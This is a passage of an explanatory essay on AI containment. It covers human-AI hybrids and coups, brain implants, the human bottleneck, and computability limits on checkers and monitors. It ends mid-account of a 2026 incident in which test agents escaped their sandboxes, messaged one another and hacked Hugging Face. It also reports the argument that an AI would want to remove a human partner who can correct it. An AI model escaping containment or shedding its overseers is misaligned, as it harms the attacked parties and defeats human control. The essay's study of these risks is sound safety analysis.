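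These groups would be hybrids in the sense that matters for control, because the people would supply the aims and legal authority while the AIs supplied most of the labour. Almost every premise applies to them, including the one about rivalry. The premise about creation applies differently, because someone could set limits on the AIs when creating them. Developers could train them to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders could check them for hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends both kinds of measures, and also recommends that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. But if the plotters control the training and the checks, only they can shape the AIs at creation.

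The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to give their AIs a great deal of power while keeping out the people who might have noticed something wrong with them. If the AIs had aims of their own, they might take power for themselves, so the coup could fail and leave humans without control of the AIs.

### What the human part makes easier

The person in a human-AI hybrid has a body and contacts outside the box, but also a name and address that the authorities can use to find them. Punishing an AI might achieve nothing if it did not mind deletion or had copies elsewhere, but most people want to avoid prison.

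As with Carlsmith's boxed AI, deterrence depends on the chance of success. Suppose a plotter values power at 100, prison at −200 and an ordinary life at 0. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A plotter who has a 10% chance alone will stay at home. One whose AI has raised the chance to 70% may not, although the punishment is as severe as before. Deterrence therefore works well against hybrids that are only slightly more capable than other people, and becomes less effective as the AI improves. It does not work at all on someone who no longer cares about the punishment.

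People are also slow, and nobody can copy them. Clarke noted that each new combination of a person and a machine needs a new person and a repeat of the process. A program could run on a thousand more computers within hours, while a group that wanted a thousand more human members would have to recruit them, and one might go to the police. The difficulty of adding people helps the authorities if the people in the hybrid do a necessary part of the work. If they only approve what the AIs propose, the group can grow by adding AIs. A person who insisted on reading every proposal would slow the group down, so according to the bottleneck argument, such people will lose their say.

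Finally, the person in a hybrid can refuse to go on, and the hybrid then loses its bank account, its signature and perhaps its access to the building. This protects others from an AI with bad aims as long as the person notices what the AI is doing and the AI still needs their help. The person's ability to refuse is no protection when the person has bad aims, unless the AI can refuse too. An AI whose aims differ from its partner's would also have a reason to become independent. As niplav observes, a human who can interfere with an AI's actions or goals is an obstacle, so the AI has an incentive to remove that human from the partnership. It would then be an ordinary uncontained AI, with whatever money and access it had gained during the partnership.

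## The view that joining people to AI keeps humans in charge

Many people who worry about powerful AI see the human half of a hybrid as the safeguard. Chalmers listed seven maxims for approaching superintelligence, starting with building human-based AI first, if possible. Creating AIs in simulated worlds came fifth. Others want ordinary people to work so closely with computers, or connect their brains to computers so directly, that no AI leaves humans behind.

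### Starting from a human mind

Chalmers's reason was that someone who designs an AI from nothing has to give it values, and a gap in them could be disastrous. He thought that if an AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. An enhanced person or an emulated brain would start with roughly the values of its human source. It would also have human faults, but Chalmers called these "imperfections that we understand well", so he thought the risks might be smaller.

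This is a comparison between a familiar danger and an unfamiliar one. Even a tyrant usually wants a world with people in it, and needs air and food like everyone else. An emulation would not need air or food, only a computer and electricity.

People's values might also change once their minds were running on a computer. Chalmers thought emulations might care more about other emulations than about ordinary people, and that designers might alter an emulation's values after starting it. In 2015, Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, and Yampolskiy collected further possibilities, including one from the economist Robin Hanson, who expects employers to copy the emulations that work well and agree to be copied. Such selection could change the values of the whole population even if no individual's values changed. For example, if 1% of emulations were willing to be copied, and their number doubled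 every year while the number of unwilling ones stayed the same, about 91% would be willing after ten years.

The larger difficulty is that other kinds of AI might well come first, as Chalmers admitted. He thought it unrealistic to deter all research on them. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy that it is easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. In 2026 there are highly capable AIs but no emulations.

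If emulation did come first, it could be very useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest emulating a team of researchers and running them much faster than everyone else. At a thousand times normal speed, the team could do a thousand years of safety research in one year. But the team would have great power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy, and Vinge's worry about rivalry would apply to them as much as to anyone.

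### Licklider's partnership

People can work with fast computers without speeding up their own brains. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. People would also handle the rare situations that the computer had not been programmed for.

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to compare them. He knew that one person was a poor sample, but the record was some evidence that a computer could do most of the work without making the decisions.

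His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. Such mutual need would give people a secure place in the partnership, because the machine would depend on them for its goals.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much military thinking until 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500.

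Licklider also noted that in some large computer-based control systems, the remaining human operators were already mainly doing jobs that engineers had been unable to automate. They were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it, and he did not count this as symbiosis. In 2026, an analyst with an AI agent could be in a partnership like the one Licklider wanted, deciding what is worth investigating, or in the position of those operators, mostly supplying a signature that the agent cannot legally give.

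### Keeping pace through an implant

Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, argues that people already form a kind of hybrid with their phones, but that typing with their thumbs makes the connection too slow. He argues that a direct link to the brain would be faster and let people keep up with AI. Vance reports that people in Silicon Valley call the union of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", and that Musk thinks Neuralink's first recipient may be an early sign of it.

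Neuralink is still small by that standard. It had 21 people in its trials in January 2026, and they used their implants for an average of 50 hours a week, according to the investment firm Social Capital. It aims for 10,000 implants a year by 2030, nearly 500 times the number of people in those trials.

The connection has become faster. Antipov (2026) reported in October, in *Рекорд мозга*, that Neuralink had announced that one participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, equivalent to picking the right square out of about 2,560 every second. The company had trained its decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and the cursor was now faster than that of healthy users, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*. In September, the second participant in Neuralink's speech trial, who has ALS, produced a phrase by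 thought, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова*.

This is a remarkable improvement for a paralysed person, but an implant that slightly outperforms a mouse would hardly change the position of somebody with working hands relative to AI.

A better implant could carry more information. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for the company's own device, on a benchmark the company designed. But this figure measures how fast the device transfers information, and does not show that a person can make choices at that speed.

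Joining people to AI may not keep them in charge, because people communicate slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist presses about ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities. They predicted that a Neuralink user would also communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that a telephone would be fast enough for this.

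Other methods of counting give higher figures. Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second, but an ordinary home internet connection may carry 100 million. If either estimate is roughly right, people are slow mainly because they take time to decide what to do or say, and a wider channel out of the brain would not change this. A wider channel into the brain might still help them take in information, as a picture conveys some things faster than a page of text.

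Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns this into a simple model of consent. Let *B* be the brain's processing capacity and *F* the flow of information between the brain and the machine that a decision requires. The person's capacity to give real consent is some function *g*(*B*, *F*) that rises with both. Since the brain has to handle the flow, *F* cannot exceed *B*, and therefore

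*g*(*B*, *F*) ≤ *g*(*B*, *B*)

A better machine can make the hybrid as a whole more intelligent, but it cannot raise the limit on what the person really agrees to, because that limit does not depend on the machine's capacity.

The model depends on Kenta Kitamura's assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the person's own brain. Someone who regards the machine as part of the person's mind would reject this. Kitamura proposes enlarging the biological part with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. This would raise the limit, but adding more tissue would also increase the risk that the patient would become somebody else.

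Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so any fixed improvement in people would help them keep pace only temporarily. If AI's ability doubled every year, a person who became ten times more capable would keep pace for an extra 3.3 years, and one who became a thousand times more capable would keep pace for an extra ten years.

### The bottleneck argument

De Garis argued that merging is pointless because the brain would do a negligible share of the processing in a hybrid with an advanced machine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers, but has argued that this would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

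Yampolskiy treats the human-AI hybrid as a fifth kind of control, alongside the four he illustrated with a self-driving car. He accepts that it might have advantages at first, when the AI is narrow and the person adds a great deal. But because the AI improves while the brain stays the same, he concludes that the person becomes a bottleneck and eventually loses any part in control, either explicitly or implicitly. For example, a company might explicitly remove an employee from control by abolishing the step at which they approve the AI's plans. The removal would be implicit if the employee kept approving the plans but no longer understood them.

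A large gap in capability does not by itself show that the person would lose control. A ship's captain supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship, and choosing between two ports takes only one bit of information. A person could direct a far more capable system in the same way if they understood the choice and the system carried it out. The bottleneck argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect that the person would stop understanding the choices or that the system would stop waiting for the person's decision.

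Speed is one reason to doubt that the human stays in charge. Suppose a hybrid makes 6,000 decisions an hour and its human can weigh 60 of them. The human examines 1% of the decisions, and the other 5,940 take effect without anyone having considered them. If the AI became ten times faster, the human's share would fall to 0.1%. If the hybrid instead waited for approval every time, it would make only 60 decisions an hour, and a rival that did not wait would be a hundred times as fast.

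Licklider's record of his working day shows where the pressure comes from. If a computer did the routine 85% instantly, he would still need the other 15% of the time, so he could work at most

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 times

as fast as before. No improvement in the computer could take him past that limit. To work a hundred times as fast, he would have to cut the time he spent thinking from 15% of the original total to 1%. At first a faster machine saves people drudgery, but beyond a certain point they can go faster only by giving up some of the judgement.

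One answer is that people need to examine closely only the important decisions. If only 50 of the 6,000 were important, the human could weigh all of those and spot-check ten of the rest. Ministers and company directors work in roughly this way. But a person who cannot look at all 6,000 decisions cannot pick out the 50. A fixed rule could make the selection, for example by sending the human every payment above a certain amount, but it would miss decisions that looked minor and turned out to matter. The alternative is to let the AI choose, which means trusting it to recognise the decisions on which it most needs correction.

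Sotala and Yampolskiy gave a different answer in 2015, when Yampolskiy was less categorical about this than he later became. They thought much depends on how the person and the AI are combined. If engineers built an artificial extension that worked on the same principles as the brain and gradually integrated with it, the person might stay roughly human and keep their original values. There would be no separate, faster system to outpace the person. If engineers instead connected the brain to very different software, the software might substantially change how the brain worked. Even smaller differences might produce what the engineer Kevin Warwick called "cyborg values".

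Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a danger, raised by Bostrom, that people might hand over so many of their skills to non-conscious modules that they would stop experiencing anything. If those modules gave their users a large advantage, people who refused them would fall behind. Even if a safe kind of extension existed, a less safe one might therefore displace it.

Nobody has built either kind, but the reply does show that the bottleneck argument applies to an unchanged brain attached to a changing machine, and is much weaker if the person's own mind can grow. Chalmers accepted this consequence. He thought people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed of artificial systems in the long run, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain one at a time.

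Yampolskiy now grants that genetic enhancement or uploading might remove the bottleneck, but he says it would amount to replacing humanity with a different species. He and Chalmers therefore disagree partly about who counts as human. Chalmers could say that people had become superintelligent, where Yampolskiy would say that people were no longer in charge. Which description is right might matter little to anyone who kept an ordinary brain.

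### Who leads in practice

Experiments on human-AI teams test whether the human adds anything. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

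| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The teams usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better partner alone. When people were better than the AI, they seemed to know when to use its help. When the AI was better, people made the team less accurate than the AI alone. The AIs in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so many tasks have probably moved from the third row of the table to the fourth.

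Some arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a good AI. Suppose an AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, with the AI right on 18% and the person right on 8%. If the person always deferred to the AI, the team would score 90%. To do better, the person would have to pick the right side in more than

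0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

of the disagreements. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the person would have to pick the right side in more than 96% of them.

People can rely on AI too little or too much. In a randomised trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so those who had it evidently made little use of its better answers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more and worked 25% faster. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, those with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

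These studies measure average performance, not control. A person who slightly lowers a team's accuracy could still be worth including if they occasionally prevent a disaster, but none of the experiments tested this possibility. The results suggest that an organisation trying to maximise its average performance will have a growing reason to remove the person, whether or not that is safe.

Chess players have gone furthest in teaming up with AI. In 1998, the year after he lost a match to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov began promoting games between human-computer teams. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For years afterwards, people cited this result as proof that a person and a machine together would be better than either alone.

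Chess programs then became so strong that people had little to add. On the usual rating scale, the best programs are roughly 700 points above the best humans, so they should score about 98% against them. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Players can still choose an opening or decide which positions the program should study for longer, but overruling its choice of move is usually a mistake.

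Chess is good evidence that people lose their say over individual moves as machines improve. But Licklider's partnership gave people the job of setting goals, and the rules of chess already fix the goal. The game is therefore poor evidence about whether people would also lose their say over what the machines are trying to achieve.

### When human feedback weakens

Perhaps the best practical argument for joining people to AI is that close integration can make the AI easier to correct. Solé and colleagues point out that integration shortens the feedback loop, so a person's correction quickly reaches the rest of the system. An analyst who watches an agent work can stop a mistake within seconds, while one who reads a weekly report may find it days too late.

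The same loop can spread errors if the person stops correcting them. Suppose each exchange with an AI weakened a user's mistaken belief by 10%. After 20 exchanges, the belief would have about 12% of its original strength. If each exchange strengthened it by 10% instead, it would end up nearly seven times as strong. Either outcome could occur in user-AI pairs that are equally close and talk equally often.

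The isolated user who grows attached to a chatbot is one example. Solé and colleagues think cognitive impairment and emotional imbalance can also weaken the human's control, but they stress that even a very capable person may be unable to stabilise the exchange. They therefore consider tightly integrated hybrids the most scalable and the most fragile kind. Their paper offers a classification rather than measurements, so it does not show how common such breakdowns are.

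Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat AI as part of the user's self. They argue that nobody can make an AI safe just by constraining it from outside, because it takes part in the thinking of the people who are supposed to constrain it. Safety would have to come from how the person and the AI regulate each other.

They worry about what they call unstructured delegation, in which people hand over the work of evaluating ideas without deciding which judgements to keep for themselves. Delegation in general does not worry them, since people have long used writing and calculators to save mental effort. But an AI can gather the evidence, weigh it and explain the result in a single answer. Users then feel that they understand the subject because an explanation is always available, but they gradually lose the ability to check it.

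The AI may also influence a decision before the person starts to think about it. Gutoreva and colleagues use the term "System 0" for this early stage, in which software selects what people see and frames their options. This is a serious problem for the human who weighs 60 decisions out of 6,000. Even if they consider all 60 carefully, the AI may have chosen which 60 they see and written the descriptions.

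As remedies, the researchers suggest that AIs justify their answers, show how uncertain they are, draw on several sources and prompt users to verify important claims. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that System 0 is still a theoretical proposal. Their more concrete suggestion is to measure the problem by comparing a person's conclusions with the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. An analyst who accepts 99% of an agent's proposals might have an excellent agent or might have stopped thinking. If the analyst sometimes worked through similar cases before seeing the proposals, how often their conclusions matched the agent's would help show which.

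Goals are harder to test this way, because there may be no right answer to compare with. *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence* (2021) warns that as people delegate work they cannot do themselves, they may gradually lose control of strategic goals and the list of things a machine must never do, as well as particular decisions. It compares the two partners to a captain and a helmsman, and suggests that even sharing the final decision equally could be risky for the human.

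This could happen even if the AI never disobeys. Suppose an analyst's agent proposes five possible projects each month and the analyst freely picks one. After three years, the analyst has made all 36 choices from lists the agent drew up. The analyst could still propose a project that isn't on the list, and the agent would carry it out. But the analyst would need to know enough about the work to think of one, which may be difficult after three years of leaving the reading to the agent.

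## Whether mathematics rules containment out

An analyst who can no longer judge an agent's work might want a program to check it instead. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can check every other program perfectly. This result concerns a stricter kind of containment than most keepers need, though some writers conclude from it that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

### The halting problem

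A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Some programs finish, or halt, such as one that counts to ten. Others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will ever halt.

Running the program can show that it halts, but it cannot show that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop in the next second. Reading the instructions may not settle the question either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18, but Pérez-Acle still described the conjecture as an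 open problem in November 2026. Until somebody proves or disproves it, nobody can say whether the program will halt.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Suppose there were a program Halts(P, X) that always said correctly whether program P halts on input X. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as the input to another program, or to itself. Anyone could then write this:

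```
Contrary(P):
    if Halts(P, P) says yes, loop forever
    if Halts(P, P) says no, stop
```

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite of what the entry says. The catalogue must be wrong about that book, but it could be right about all the others.

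### From halting to harm

In 2021, the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues published the final version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which applies Turing's result to a program that checks other programs for danger. The paper defines Harm(R, D) as a procedure that always correctly determines whether running program R on input D will harm humans. For a superintelligence, R is the AI's program and D is the state of the world. A second procedure, Control(R, D), lets the program run if Harm classifies it as harmless and stops it otherwise.

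To show that Harm cannot exist, the researchers take any program T and any input I, and build a new program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. The computer reaches the harmful second line only if T halts. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if T halts on I, and harmless if T runs forever. A perfect Harm procedure could be applied to HaltHarm to determine whether T halts, for any T and any I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so there is no perfect Harm procedure.

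This step isn't specific to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. Judging the machine would then involve judging every program it might run, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The proof works even if there is only one harmful instruction and everyone agrees on what it is, so it does not depend on harm being vague. Anyone containing a real AI would also have to decide what counts as harm.

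### What the proof rules out

The proof shows only that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible program. A procedure could still judge most programs correctly, or all programs of a certain kind. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk trace the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved a similar result in 1953 for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. The researchers point out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

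*Superintelligence cannot be contained* uses "busy beavers", simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting, to illustrate the difficulty. No single method can find the busy beaver for every number of internal states. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the case of five states, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. Volunteers in an online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but this case took decades, and a five-state machine is tiny compared with any AI.

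Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a practical checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate. They note that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

A low error rate is less reassuring if an adversary chooses the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% of those whose status was clear were unsafe. A checker that watched each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but one that watched for 128 steps missed none, so difficult cases seem to be rare among random programs. But a checker that is wrong about one program in a million will be wrong every time if an AI keeps submitting that program. Adding randomness to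 the checker does not solve this. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker using coin flips cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, because it could then be turned into one that is always right, which is impossible.

### A checker that may refuse

The Control procedure must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run. Keepers who care mainly about safety can drop the second requirement and refuse to run any program they cannot prove safe.

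Suppose programs in a chemical plant can do harm only through one instruction, OPEN, which releases a toxic gas. A simple checker approves only programs that do not contain OPEN.

| Program | Harmful? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Print "hello" | No | Approve |
| Add two numbers and print the total | No | Approve |
| Count upwards forever, printing each number | No | Approve |
| Wait ten seconds, then OPEN | Yes | Refuse |
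| Add up the first 100 odd numbers, then OPEN if the total is not 10,000 | No | Refuse |

This checker always reaches a verdict and never approves a harmful program. It approves the third program even though that program never halts. If HaltHarm's second line were OPEN, the checker would refuse it for any T, without working out whether T halts. Its only mistake is refusing the last program, which is harmless because the first 100 odd numbers do add up to 10,000.

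A better checker could do the sum and approve that program too. But Pérez-Acle proves that every checker that never approves a harmful program must also fail to approve some harmless ones. Somebody can write a program that looks for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and opens the valve if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the checker would approve a harmful program, which it never does. The program therefore never finds the evidence or opens the valve, so it is harmless, but the checker cannot approve it. An AI would gain nothing from this trick, since it would only prevent its own harmless program from being approved.

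How many safe programs a checker refuses depends on the checker. Pérez-Acle applied the toy checker's rule to every possible machine of a very simple type. The rule approved 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. Better methods reached a verdict on 98% of 483,641 short programs and were never wrong. Some systems in use accept that they will refuse some safe programs. The eBPF verifier, for example, lets an extension into the core of an operating system only if it can prove the extension safe.

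Keepers also don't have to approve every harmless program, only the ones they need. Pérez-Acle advises them to choose rules they can check against a finite record. By watching a program, they can confirm that it obtained permission before it first changed a file, but not that it will never do harm.

### AI that halts by design

Refusing to run unproved programs makes sense only if enough useful programs remain. CSER argues that designers can write programs that are easier to check, and can build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its work. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people compute things for a reason, and so would a useful AI.

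Melo and colleagues develop this into a proposal that designers build AIs from parts with proven properties and make sure that every AI halts. A single pass through an ordinary neural network already halts, because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. A second program, the judge, can then inspect the output and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. If the judge also halts and classifies every output correctly, the combined system never releases an unacceptable one.

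An agent loses this guarantee because another program calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished, which may never happen. The simplest remedy is a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI a score that falls with time:

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that keeps rising with time *t*. If no reward is above 100 and the penalty rises by one point a minute, then after 100 minutes the penalty would exceed any reward the AI could get. But this works only if the AI actually pursues that score, which its keepers would want to check. A counter outside the model does not depend on the AI's aims.

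An AI that halts can still do harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues claim only that halting makes safety decidable, meaning that some procedure could always settle whether the AI is safe. They also admit that the hard part is the judge, which checks the AI's outputs. A judge that checks whether an output is a number between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that is always right about medical or political advice.

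Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected the idea of restricting an AI to the kinds of program that can be checked. Methods for proving programs correct work on highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while an AI that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to be much more general. They add that machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour even harder to predict. Nobody writes a trained network line by line, so a checker has no programmer's reasoning to follow.

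Trying every input would not work either. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Nobody has proved that any leading language model of 2026 will never give harmful advice, and a keeper who insisted on such a proof would have to reject them all.

This is a good reason not to rely on proofs about the AI itself, but keepers can still check what it produces. In Pérez-Acle's main example, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run. The assistant could be a network that nobody understands, as long as each program came with a proof of safety that a simple checker could verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that this requirement would also block safe actions whose proofs were too complex.

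*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. CSER's point about pencil and paper applies here too, because a system that can run any program need not run the unpredictable ones. But CSER concedes that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

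### Finite memory and deadlines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. So in principle, anyone could find out whether it halts by running it for 2^*m* steps.

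This is hopeless in practice because with only 300 bits, the machine could have 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an ordinary phone has billions of bits. Melo and colleagues therefore want limits closer to 2^80 steps, which a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would complete in two weeks.

If a program has a deadline, a checker can run it in a sandbox until then and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. As in Turing's proof, the reason is that a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a test of eight checkers, each had to judge a program written to defeat it, under eight different deadlines. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong. One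 of the seven refused every program, and its error would not have hurt anyone, because the program it refused then did nothing harmful.

Sandbox testing is less useful for an agent that reads new information as it works, because an agent that was harmless with Monday's emails may cause harm after reading Tuesday's. In the proof, a superintelligence's input is the state of the world, which nobody can copy into a sandbox.

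Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reached a similar result about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no procedure can always tell whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. But a checker can efficiently certify safety over a limited number of steps. A certificate for 1,000 steps would not cover step 1,001, so the keepers would have to stop the agent or renew the certificate.

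### AIs that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that making AIs finite does not solve the problem. A procedure can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but the check may take impossibly long. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10^44, and no computer could examine them all. A 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot also implies that no procedure can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds in all finite systems. This matters for an AI that rewrites itself, because its keepers may not know which system it will become. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, in general, no procedure can tell beforehand whether a safety property will still hold after the next change.

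Here too, keepers could refuse any change that they cannot prove safe, or pause the AI and check each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita notes that restricting changes gives up some of the AI's ability to improve, while pausing it makes people wait, perhaps for a very long time. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This seems too strong, because he accepts that his theorem may not apply when keepers permit only a small, fixed set of changes. An AI could keep improving within that set, though perhaps not by much.

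He also argues that a second AI would not help as the checker, because it would have to be as general as the fully general AI it checked, and would then need a checker of its own. This is true only if the checker has to understand everything the first AI might do. The chemical plant's checker could safely judge many programs far more complex than itself because it was allowed to reject them.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more relevant to current practice. If a checker approves any system that behaves well on a finite set of tests, there is always a possible system that passes them all and misbehaves on some other input. A checker that reads the program can avoid this problem, just as anyone can prove that doubling a whole number gives an even number without trying every whole number. But people mostly judge language models by testing them, so a model could pass every test and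 still misbehave on other inputs. Whether a particular model does so is, he says, an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

### Isolation without prediction

Keepers can prevent an action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. Suppose the plant's engineers put a lock on the valve that blocks every OPEN instruction. HaltHarm could then run safely even if T halted, and nobody would need to know in advance whether T would halt. Pérez-Acle says his theorems allow working systems such as monitors that intercept forbidden actions. The software layer in *Containment Verification* also works this way, letting through only permitted actions whatever the AI outputs.

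The extreme case is a sealed computer with no outputs. Alfonseca and colleagues object, as Chalmers did, that it would be useless. They call a machine containable only if its keepers can stop everything harmful and allow everything else. By that definition, a sealed box does not contain the AI inside it, although most people would say it does. They therefore prove that no one can get all the safe benefits of an AI with no risk. Yampolskiy's wider case against control and the physical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to use involve facts about people and machines that this proof leaves out.

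A lock works well on a valve because the forbidden instruction is recognisable. A lock for advice is much harder to build, since the harm depends on what people do after reading the advice. This is Chalmers's old problem of an AI that escapes through the people who listen to it, and computability theory adds little to it. A gatekeeper reading an oracle's answer has a finite text to judge, and no theorem implies that they must judge it wrongly. They may still misjudge it, because they cannot be sure how they or anyone else will act on it.

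## What the containment failures of 2026 show

No theorem rules out a box that works, so we have to judge how well boxes hold partly from experience. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which models under test reached the internet or attacked other organisations' computers. Most of the tests measured how good the models were at hacking. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

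### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case was an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

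Both limits failed. Agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. There they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents also used a few accounts on other services and later took over part of OpenAI's research network.

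Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives two and a half days, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about four and a half. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the attack to July 8 and its peak to between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's own timeline explains most of the difference.

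| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff let the test continue |
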